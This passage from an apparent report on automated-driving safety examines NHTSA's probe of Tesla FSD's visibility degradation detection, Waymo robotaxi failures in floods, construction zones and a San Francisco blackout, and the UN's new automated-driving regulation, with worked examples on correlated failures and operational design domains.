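A monitor that requires positive evidence that the road is empty needs sensors that can tell an empty road from one with an undetected obstacle. Low sun, fog and dust can remove this ability even when every component works. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a useful case because it relies on cameras alone. Despite its name, FSD is Level 2 driver assistance, so a driver has to supervise it.

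Tesla's cars used cameras and radar until mid-2021, when the company began switching to cameras only. Tesla developed software for the camera-only cars, which the regulator NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, to detect when the cameras are performing badly and warn the driver. It is in effect an exit monitor for one condition, visibility.

### The investigation

NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2024, after four reports of Teslas that entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged and then crashed. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles and described the problem broadly, as a failure of engineering controls to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

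On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Sriram and Shepardson of Reuters describe as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. The new notice, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA will also analyse six more recent incidents. It now alleges a narrower defect, that the degradation detection system fails "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

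In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. In a notice with the same title and date that closed the preliminary stage, NHTSA adds that Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

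Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Using the sensor's raw counts could plausibly preserve detail that ordinary image processing loses in very bright or dark areas, but it can't recover light that a dust cloud has blocked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July 2026, asks for a technical description of the capability, the test results and a list of the cars that have it.

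Most of the evidence isn't public. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on NHTSA's investigation page and found that nearly all were either completely redacted or devoted to Tesla's requests for redaction. In August, NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight items in its information request, including those about photon counting, software changes and individual crashes (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

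### How to read nine crashes

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles doesn't give a failure rate. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but this won't show how many of those miles were in fog or glare. The count may also be low. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for such crashes. In a separate inquiry, NHTSA is examining numerous crash reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

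Supervision also hides failures. If FSD loses visibility without warning and the driver brakes in time, there is no crash to report. If drivers caught 99 of every 100 such failures that would otherwise end in a crash, nine crashes would imply about 900 of these failures. The true share might be far higher or lower, and nobody outside Tesla can estimate it from the public documents.

Crash reports also don't include the occasions when the detector worked and the driver took over. The nine cases therefore show how exit detection can fail in supervised driver assistance, but not how often. They are even weaker evidence about a driverless system with a declared ODD, whose developer may use other sensors, set a visibility limit and stop the whole fleet in fog.

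### One cause for two failures

Complete loss of vision is fairly easy to detect. If the sun saturates half of a camera's sensor, half the picture is white, and a short program can measure that. Mud on the lens leaves a patch that stays still while the scene moves. Partial loss is harder, because the picture may still look like an ordinary view of an emptier road.

Fog shows why. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5 per cent of its original value, and contrast falls exponentially on the way there. If visibility is *V*, an object at distance *d* keeps a share of its contrast equal to

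0.05^(*d*/*V*)

When visibility is 100 metres, a lane marking 10 metres ahead keeps about 74 per cent of its contrast, while a car 80 metres ahead keeps about 9 per cent. The software can therefore still follow the lane when a grey car has almost disappeared. At 90 km/h, it would have to start reacting to a stationary car from roughly 80 metres away.

The degradation detector receives the same picture. It has to distinguish fog from open road in the blank area ahead, but the fog has removed much of the detail that would separate them. In the extreme case, the two scenes produce the same image. Fang and colleagues' theorem concerns this overlap.

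The missed object and the missed exit thus share a cause, which makes the combined failure more likely than the separate error rates suggest. The probability of the dangerous case is

P(car missed and no alert) = P(car missed) × P(no alert, given that the car was missed)

Suppose that in dust the software misses a car ahead in 5 per cent of encounters and gives no alert in 10 per cent. If the two failures were independent, they would occur together in 0.5 per cent of encounters. But if the software gives no alert in 80 per cent of the encounters in which it misses the car, they occur together in 4 per cent. A safety case that multiplied the two separate rates would then understate how often both failures occur together by a factor of eight.

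NHTSA's findings fit this account but don't prove it. In the additional crashes, the system alerted the driver late or not at all and also failed to detect a vehicle. A crash is more likely when both failures occur, so many crashes would involve both even if the failures were independent. To measure how dependent the failures are, Tesla would need records of ordinary drives through fog, glare and dust, including those that ended without incident.

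The detector seems to be trained on data. NHTSA asks for the size of the training, validation and test sets behind two updates, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and how many examples in each set contain fog, glare or airborne dust. These conditions are familiar, so Tesla can collect examples of them on both sides of the boundary. The problem is that these conditions, although listed, weaken the evidence that they are present.

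The boundary is also hard to state. NHTSA's letter defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle can't clear and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain may not count if the wipers can deal with it, nor darkness if the headlights can. Because this definition depends on what the system can do, the same fog could be outside the limits of one software version and inside those of the next. NHTSA asks Tesla for maximum detection distances in fog, smoke and glare, which a tester could measure independently of the alert. It also asks which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

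### Late alerts and quiet alerts

A correct alert is useful only if the driver has time to act on it. Suppose a car travels at 90 km/h towards a stationary vehicle in fog with visibility of 100 metres. If the software takes one second to detect the fog and issue an alert, and the driver takes two seconds to respond, the car covers 75 metres before it starts to brake. It needs another 62.5 metres to stop at 5 m/s², or nearly 138 metres in all. An alert issued only when the stationary vehicle becomes visible is therefore too late, so the software has to warn the driver about the fog itself before then.

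A more sensitive detector would give earlier warnings but also more false ones. NHTSA asks Tesla for the detector's thresholds and its counts of correct and false detections. It also asks how Tesla reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether that led to more missed detections.

In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's reasons and for any study of how the change affects drivers. The Playtech news article *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*, in Romanian, points out that a more discreet warning disturbs the driver less but is easier to ignore when the cameras no longer provide enough information. The change might have been reasonable if many of the old alerts were false, but an outsider can't judge it without the false-alarm rate.

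### Signals from outside the picture

Breaking the dependence requires evidence that the same glare, fog or dust doesn't distort in the same way. Several sources could provide it.

| Source | What it could add | Its own weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radar | distance and relative speed of a vehicle that the cameras can't detect | reflections and misidentified objects |
| Lidar | distances measured with its own light, including at night | fog and dust scatter that light too |
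| Clock, position and heading | a prediction of when low sun will shine into the camera | no information about fog or dust |
| Weather reports and roadside visibility sensors | warning of fog before the car reaches it | a dust cloud behind one tractor |
| Map of fixed landmarks | the distance at which a known sign should become visible | roads without signs, or an old map |
| The driver | a human view of the road from a different position | inattention, and eyes that the same fog and sun affect |

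Radar addresses both failures. If the cameras detect an open road and the radar detects a vehicle 60 metres ahead, the car may be able to brake for the vehicle, and the disagreement is evidence that the cameras have lost visibility. The radar might instead have picked up a reflection from a bridge. The software can decide whether to slow down and warn the driver without determining which sensor is right, but too many false disagreements would lead drivers to ignore the alerts again.

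The landmark check needs no additional sensor. If a map shows a large sign 150 metres ahead but the cameras don't detect it until the car is 60 metres away, visibility has probably fallen. The check still relies on the cameras, but the map independently shows what should be in the picture. Where there are signs, the car can therefore distinguish poor visibility from an empty scene. It could then restrict its own permitted domain, as Colwell proposed for failed components, for example by lowering its maximum speed.

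NHTSA became interested in radar because Tesla gave it an internal document entitled "Radar Saves Us". The document appears relevant to the agency's questions about changes in the detection system and what Tesla understood about the limits of using only cameras, so NHTSA has asked for the emails, tests and reports behind it. The document's contents aren't public, and Playtech cautions that the title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical scenario. The title doesn't establish that Tesla considers removing radar a mistake.

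Radar doesn't guarantee that a car will brake for an obstacle in glare either. On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla Model S, running the company's earlier Autopilot system, hit a lorry crossing the road. Tesla said the cameras had failed to distinguish the lorry's white side from a brightly lit sky, Teslarati reported. The car was built when Tesla also fitted radar, but it didn't brake. That summer NHTSA asked Tesla how Autopilot determined whether its sensor input was "compromised or degraded" and how it notified the driver, and ten years later the agency is asking much the same questions about FSD.

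### Who guards the boundary

Brown's crash also began a dispute about whether a Level 2 system should enforce its own limits. He was on a divided road with occasional intersections. Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on such roads, but the software allowed automated steering there at up to 90 mph, according to BloombergNEF. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, said the system had worked as designed but was designed for "a limited range of environments".

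The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and to Brown's inattention, which resulted from relying too much on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had permitted this. The NTSB recommended that carmakers prevent drivers from activating automated features in situations the features weren't designed for, according to ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation* (2017). It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that manufacturers had built in such safeguards.

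Tesla maintains that the supervising driver decides. It told Fortune (2017) that it would evaluate the recommendations and keep making clear that drivers must "remain attentive at all times". According to a January 2026 news report republished by FIPA, Tesla has made the same argument to regulators and courts, saying it has repeatedly told drivers that the system can't drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene.

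SAE International's taxonomy gives this position some support, because its definition of Level 2 doesn't require a feature to monitor its ODD. On the road in Florida, the driver also had the necessary information, since anyone can tell that a road has intersections. But maps show intersections too, so a safeguard against that misuse needs only the car's position and a list of suitable roads. It doesn't have to recognise anything in the street.

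Tesla's argument works less well for visibility. A driver can tell that the sun is low, but not whether the cameras still detect the car ahead. A driver behind a sun visor may see that car clearly and assume that FSD has detected it too, when the cameras have lost it. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. Drivers can keep FSD within its visibility limits only if the software warns them, and that warning is at issue in the investigation.

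Tesla's public statements make the driver's task harder. NHTSA lists 15 examples and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Elon Musk replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Tesla's website describes FSD as a system that "Drives for You" and states in a footnote that active supervision is necessary.

The NTSB raised the issue repeatedly. In March 2019 another Tesla with Autopilot engaged hit a lorry and its trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the car's driver, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020). In its report on a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, the NTSB listed the assessment of ODD risks and insufficient federal oversight among the safety issues. It then recommended that NHTSA evaluate whether drivers'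 ability to use Autopilot outside its intended ODD posed an unreasonable risk, and NHTSA (2020) reproduced that recommendation in its reply.

In 2021 Jennifer Homendy, by then the Board's chair, wrote to Tesla that the potential for misuse required a change in design. According to IndustryWeek's report on her letter, five other carmakers had responded to the 2017 recommendations and outlined what they were doing, but Tesla had never officially responded. The Board can only make recommendations, PBS explained, so it couldn't compel Tesla to respond.

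FSD is still designed to be supervised by a driver. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the version 15 release notes from November 2026. In them, Tesla promises better speed handling in bad weather and attention monitoring that works with more hats and sunglasses but is less strict in the faster driving profiles. At higher speeds, a late alert leaves an inattentive driver less time to recover.

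On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs. These cars have no permanently attached steering wheel or brake pedal, so a passenger who notices a stationary car through glare has no pedal to brake with. NHTSA opened an inquiry on the day service began, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), but it concerns the cars' certification under federal safety standards, not their performance in fog.

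## Waymo's robotaxis on flooded roads, closed ramps and dark junctions

Waymo, Google's sister company, carries passengers in Level 4 cars with nobody at the wheel. When conditions fall outside the ODD, the car has to detect this and respond, with whatever help Waymo's staff can give remotely. Between December 2025 and November 2026, a power cut, several floods and a series of freeway closures tested this arrangement in service. American manufacturers must report safety recalls to NHTSA, so some of these failures have an official account of what the car detected.

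In California, a manufacturer needs approval from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it enlarges the area of its ODD. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), Waymo's area covered San Francisco and part of a neighbouring county in 2022, and by November 2025 it also included large areas in both halves of the state. The commission, which licenses the passenger service, approved the latest expansion in August 2026, despite a protest from San Diego's transit operator that stalled robotaxis could block its trolleys. Commission staff replied that the DMV is responsible for deciding whether the cars drive safely.

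### From San Antonio to San Francisco

Waymo had already stopped service because of flood risk before the 2026 floods. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports that the company paused its Bay Area service on 25 December 2025 because of a flash flood warning.

Waymo opened in San Antonio, Texas, two months later. In April 2026 one of its cars got stuck in floodwater there, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Later that month an empty car drove onto another flooded road, and the water carried it into Salado Creek. KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026) gives the day's rainfall at the airport as 4.42 inches (112 mm).

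NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the recall filing, establishes that the second event happened on Monday 20 April, not Tuesday 21 April as reported in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo temporarily suspends San Antonio operations after vehicle swept away by floodwaters* (2026). According to the filing, the car was on a road with a 40 mph limit when it "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed".

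Waymo restricted its fleet the same day, and its Safety Board decided on a recall on 24 April. The recall covered all 3,791 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of the driverless system. Waymo filed it after the restrictions were in place, but sources differ on the date. The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* gives 30 April, the regulator's acknowledgement gives 1 May, and the published form gives 6 May.

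The defect was that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross. Waymo had no software fix ready, so as an interim remedy it used weather controls and map changes to narrow the system's "approved scope of operation" so that it excluded more of the conditions in which a car might meet flooding on a faster road. The regulator's letter, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), requires Waymo to amend its report with a description of the final remedy.

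Every affected car had the interim remedy by the end of 20 April, but a month later Waymo's cars were again driving onto flooded streets. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes footage of a car in Atlanta standing in water almost up to its headlights. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* lists Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio among the cities where service stopped.

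Waymo resumed picking up passengers in San Antonio in September, more than four months after the car went into the creek (Karlis, 2026, *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers after flood waters swept away*). By then it had updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjust the route, and its weather alerts to react faster to heavy rain (CultureMap San Antonio, 2026, *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident*).

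On 18 November a storm dropped 58.7 mm of rain on central San Francisco, nearly the average for the whole month. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026), in Spanish, reports that Waymo had followed the storm for hours and already reduced its fleet. At least five cars still stalled, by the mayor's count, and Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m. One passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction, and remote operators took half an hour to move it to the right-hand lane.

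Five days later Waymo stopped its Bay Area service at 4 a.m., before the next storm arrived. It cited the forecast, the year's highest tides and official safety advisories, according to WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

### Sensing, deciding and forecasting

A robotaxi can end up in floodwater because its sensors don't detect the water, because its software detects the water but doesn't stop the car, or because nobody predicted the flood, so nobody kept the car off the road. Each failure needs a different remedy.

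In San Antonio the sensors worked, but the response failed. The software had a category for water that might be too deep, so someone at Waymo had foreseen flooded lanes. The open-world argument concerns kinds of situation that nobody listed, so it doesn't cover this failure.

The recall report doesn't explain why the software treated faster roads differently. One possible reason is that stopping there is more dangerous, because traffic behind may not stop in time. Suppose driving into deep water is 500 times as harmful as stopping on a quiet street. By the same rule as for plastic bags and boxes, the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water exceeds 0.2 per cent. If stopping on a faster road is 20 times as harmful as stopping on a quiet street, the threshold there rises to 4 per cent. At an estimated chance of 2 per cent, the car would stop on the quiet street but carry on along the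 faster road. Slowing down is a reasonable compromise for a large puddle, but a strong current can carry off a slow car too.

Better information about depth would make this choice easier. A sensor that detects the surface of muddy water can't necessarily measure how far below it the road lies, but a detailed map could help. If the road dips by 80 cm and the water's edge lies 30 cm below the top of the dip, the water is about 50 cm deep at the lowest point. This estimate would be wrong if the flood had washed the road away.

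The San Francisco cars may have made the opposite error. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes them as "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. A car that stops at the edge of a flood has responded better than the one in San Antonio, even if it blocks the street, but a car that breaks down in the middle has not. The press accounts describe one car stopped on a flooded crosswalk and another disabled on a flooded stretch of road, but they don't establish how far either had driven into the water.

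Forecasting is the one safeguard that works before a car meets any water, and it corresponds to the mission check among Gyllenhammar's strategies. A weather service can warn a whole county, but whether a particular dip floods may depend on a blocked drain. The operator must therefore stop cars across a city because of a few bad junctions, accept that some cars will reach those junctions, or reduce the fleet so that fewer do. If 300 cars in a storm would lead to 15 strandings, 100 similar cars would lead to about five. On 23 November Waymo chose to have no cars in service, which protects them from floodwater whatever their sensors can detect but also rules out every trip on dry streets.

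### Closed ramps and cones

Waymo's robotaxis also entered freeway construction zones in the same months, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. In the Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

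Waymo says its cars entered the Bay Area construction zones either because the software failed to recognise the zone or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. It doesn't say how many cars each cause affected. The first is a failure of sensing, and the second is a failure of decision, like the one in San Antonio. CBS News's *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes a passenger, Elliot Slade, on a ride through a construction zone that May. He said there were signs, lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up.

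The Phoenix closures were "pre-planned", so the road authority knew about them before the cars arrived. A current map could have kept the cars off those ramps without their having to recognise any signs. Five cars made the same mistake on one day. Human drivers miss signs for separate reasons, but robotaxis share their software, so when one car fails to recognise a closure, the next can make the same mistake.

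Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of events, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. From 16 June it installed software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car if it may already be inside one. It also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and give remote assistants more scope to help. Cars began returning to the freeways on 25 June. Waymo defended its conduct by saying that it had restricted the service voluntarily, told the regulators and chosen to file the recall (quoted in Quartz, 2026).

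The fix did not always work. In November three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from every freeway in California, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo said the Route 101 encounters had caused no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway service in other states as well. Nobody has published how many closures the updated cars handled correctly, so their failure rate is unknown.

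### Narrowing after an incident

On the morning of 20 April, Waymo's cars were allowed to use the flooded road in San Antonio. By the evening, Waymo had excluded roads and times with an elevated risk of that kind of flood. This changed where and when the cars could drive, but not yet what a car does when it detects deep water. On the freeways, too, Waymo's first step in April and again in May was to withdraw the cars.

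There are good reasons to revise the ODD after deployment. Hawkins advises developers to do so throughout a system's life, and Waymo owns every affected car, so it could apply a new limit to all 3,791 of them within hours, faster than anyone could change the habits of that many human drivers.

However, narrowing the domain after a failure comes too late to answer the open-world argument. A developer who removes each failure's conditions from the domain can always truthfully claim that no known failure lies inside it. But the claim that matters is about the domain as it stood before the failure, because that is where the passengers were. The car that ended up in a creek on 20 April showed that coverage of that domain was inadequate.

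The new boundary also has to be detectable. A car can't measure an "elevated risk of encountering" a flood by examining the road ahead. Staff or software must infer the risk from forecasts and maps, and the Atlanta car suggests that this inference failed within about a month. Atlanta also shows why the unsolved part still mattered, because whenever the forecast misses a flood, the car has to detect the water and decide what to do about it.

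These repeated failures involved familiar things. Published taxonomies and regulations already list weather and roadworks, and a developer could collect thousands of pictures of cones, so a longer list would not have helped in San Antonio or Phoenix. The events suggest that listing a condition is a small part of handling it. They are poor evidence that the world contains too many kinds of situation to list.

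An outsider can rarely tell which premise failed, because the working limits aren't public in detail. In January 2026 the California commission considered whether companies should have to publish later changes to their ODDs. Waymo opposed the idea, arguing that the DMV already describes each company's ODD on its website. Readers can't determine from a general description whether Waymo had approved a particular road for a particular rainy hour.

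### The crash record

Waymo's main defence is its record over all driving. In December 2025 it cited more than 100 million fully autonomous miles and "a record of improving road safety". The insurance study and company figures on crash reductions support that claim, and so does some independent journalism. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) includes the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found Waymo's crash rate per million miles falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year, but the company had also put more cars on the road. The newspaper's later *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) adds that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo's vehicles caused no injuries.

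Both San Antonio cars were empty, and nobody was hurt. A handful of flooded cars and 16 reported entries into construction zones aren't enough to show that Waymo is more dangerous than human drivers, who also drive into floodwater and past closure signs. A fair comparison would need the number of floods and closures each group encountered and how each fared.

The good overall record also doesn't show how safe the cars are in floods, because a company can have an excellent average even if there are conditions in which its cars should not be on the road. Suppose one mile in 10,000 involves standing water, and robotaxis crash there at 100 times their usual rate. Their total crash rate would rise by about 1 per cent, which nobody would notice in the annual figures.

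### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

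In January, Waymo (2026) told regulators that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside assistance. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that the count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and by other drivers' erratic behaviour. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority later wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, confusing stops with cars. In its account of a city hearing in March, it also reported that staff or first responders had to retrieve at least 63 robotaxis by hand.

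*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) presents the city's side. SFMTA filed it on behalf of itself and the fire, police and emergency departments. The two filings together give a timeline.

| Time | Event | Account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12:00 | Waymo's cars detect the first dark signals | Waymo |
| 14:20 | The first fire crew reaches the substation and has to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
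| about 15:00 | Waymo starts calling cars back because some of its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| about 17:00 | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual volume | Waymo |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car on its route delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 17:43 | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a street near a working fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later | SFMTA |
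| about 17:55 | Waymo suspends the service | Waymo |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives the most reports of problems | SFMTA |

The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stuck Waymo cars blocked public transport. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold, until the mayor contacted the company himself. The city acknowledges that it can't cleanly separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut, and that its records probably miss many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency.

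It is debatable whether the cars had left their ODD. Waymo says they can handle dark signals, and crossing 7,000 of them is good evidence that they usually can. On that view, the cars stayed inside their ODD throughout. But handling a dark signal sometimes involved a quick answer from a person. If the ODD depends on remote assistance being available, hundreds of cars risked leaving it at the same time when that assistance fell behind, even though nothing had changed in any individual car.

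A simple model with invented numbers shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose a company has 800 cars in an area and 20 assistants, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request. On an ordinary day each car sends one request an hour, which keeps about seven assistants busy. During a power cut, each car needs an answer after every six minutes of driving. The assistants can answer 40 requests a minute, which is enough to keep 240 cars moving. The other 560 are stopped at any given time, and each stop lasts about 14 minutes. The company would need at least 62 assistants to avoid a queue. The real numbers aren't public. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars.

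Failures also do more harm when they happen together than when the same number are spread out. If each of 829 cars had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of needing retrieval on any day, the city would average slightly less than one retrieval a day. One evening with 63 retrievals every 76 days, and none in between, would give the same average. A tow crew can deal with one car a day, but 63 in an evening overwhelm it, and they come when the fire service has the most calls. A safety argument that multiplies a rate per car by the number of cars will therefore understate the harm from a shared cause. Semafor reports a similar problem at Baidu, where at least a hundred robotaxis stopped abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city in April 2026.

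The response premise probably holds for one car at a dark junction, where waiting for confirmation is safe and driving on without it might not be. Mass Transit's *CA* describes a choice between caution, which may obstruct traffic, and driving quickly through the dark signal so that other cars can move. When many cars wait, they can together delay an ambulance, and none of them would detect that its own stop contributed to the delay. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, and it means testing one car at one dark junction could not have revealed the problem. Missy Cummings of George Mason University concluded that governments need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi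 Readiness During Crises* (2025).

Waymo apologised at the hearing and has since made changes. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now triggers an alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. This should reduce waiting, but it also gives people fewer chances to stop a car from crossing at the wrong moment. The city is more worried about an earthquake that takes out communications as well as power, because a car without a connection could neither send a request nor learn that its region was blacked out. It has therefore asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them.

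California has since adopted rules that let local officials close an area to driverless cars. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, cars outside the zone may not enter, and cars inside must leave. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* gives the time limits as 30 seconds to answer a first responder's call and two minutes to clear a zone. Such a zone is a geofence drawn during the emergency, so a car can comply by checking its position. The car still needs a connection to receive the order and a clear street to leave by, and on 20 December traffic had blocked many of the streets.

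## UN Regulation 185 and the safety case for an automated driving system

A manufacturer that sells in many countries may have to validate the same vehicle again under each country's rules. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, which are meant to reduce that work. Unlike Regulation 157, which covers one function on one kind of road, the new texts cover any automated driving system in a car, bus or lorry, and the manufacturer declares where and when the system can drive. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, calls the approach technology-neutral and performance-based.

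The forum adopted two texts because its members belong to two treaties. According to an AFP report in The Korea Herald, more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted on Regulation 185, all in favour. Under that agreement, a vehicle made in one member country can be sold in the others without further controls. The United States, Canada and China aren't parties to it, but were among 13 countries that voted to add the same rules to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. The European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom also backed the rules. According to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the rules are a common basis on which each country can issue its own approvals, but they don't give driverless cars automatic access to public roads.

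Regulation 185 will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object. The depositary notification (United Nations, 2026), which formally notifies the parties of the regulation, is dated 30 July 2026 and gives them six months to do so. At least 13 of the 62 parties would have to object to block it, which seems unlikely after a unanimous vote. The secretary of the working party behind the rules also told AFP January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave the wait as roughly a month.

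Global Technical Regulation 26 has no common starting date. After the vote establishes such a regulation, each country begins its own process for adopting all or part of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). A country that decides it can't do so has to explain why in writing. China has already published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations.

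### What a manufacturer has to declare

In the UN definition, given in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, an ODD belongs to a feature of an ADS, so one car could have a motorway feature and a parking feature, each with its own ODD. According to AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, the January draft required a manufacturer's ODD description to define the geographic boundaries and road types, the weather, light and traffic density for which the manufacturer had validated the feature, and the operational scenarios that the feature could handle.

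The rules don't yet include a common vocabulary for describing an ODD. The UN's informal working group on automated driving lists an ODD taxonomy among the items missing from the first versions of the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the group's plans for future work. Manufacturers can use ISO 34503, but an authority may still have to compare ODDs written in different vocabularies.

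When a vehicle leaves its ODD, it may have to reach a mitigated risk condition, the UN texts' term for a minimal risk condition. In April, SAE International proposed guidance under which every feature must aim to stop the vehicle in a safe location while obeying traffic rules, whether or not the feature relies on a user who can take over (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). The regulation sets out when a vehicle needs to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it should get there or what the end state is. Under a July proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle is expected to have stopped completely and applied its parking brake, perhaps with its hazard lights on.

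This leaves a gap in what manufacturers have to report. They must report when a vehicle needs to reach a mitigated risk condition and fails to. But a proposal from SAE International, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), pointed out that they don't have to report a vehicle that reaches that condition in an unsafe place, because the regulation doesn't define one. On that reading, a robotaxi that stops correctly but blocks an ambulance has not failed under this item. Another item might still cover it, and the draft separately required an ADS to react properly to emergency vehicles and avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic. But the San Francisco power cut showed that cars can do a lot of harm even when they stop as designed.

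### From the domain to behaviours and tests

The drafters derive tests from the ODD in two steps. A working paper for the relevant annex has the title *ODD-based Behavioural Competencies and Scenario Identification Approach*. A behavioural competency is something the vehicle must be able to do, such as overtake a cyclist or give way to a pedestrian. For the town shuttle, the derivation might go as follows:

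1. The ODD includes minor roads and cyclists.
2. The shuttle therefore needs competencies such as following a cyclist, overtaking one, and giving way to one who turns across its path.
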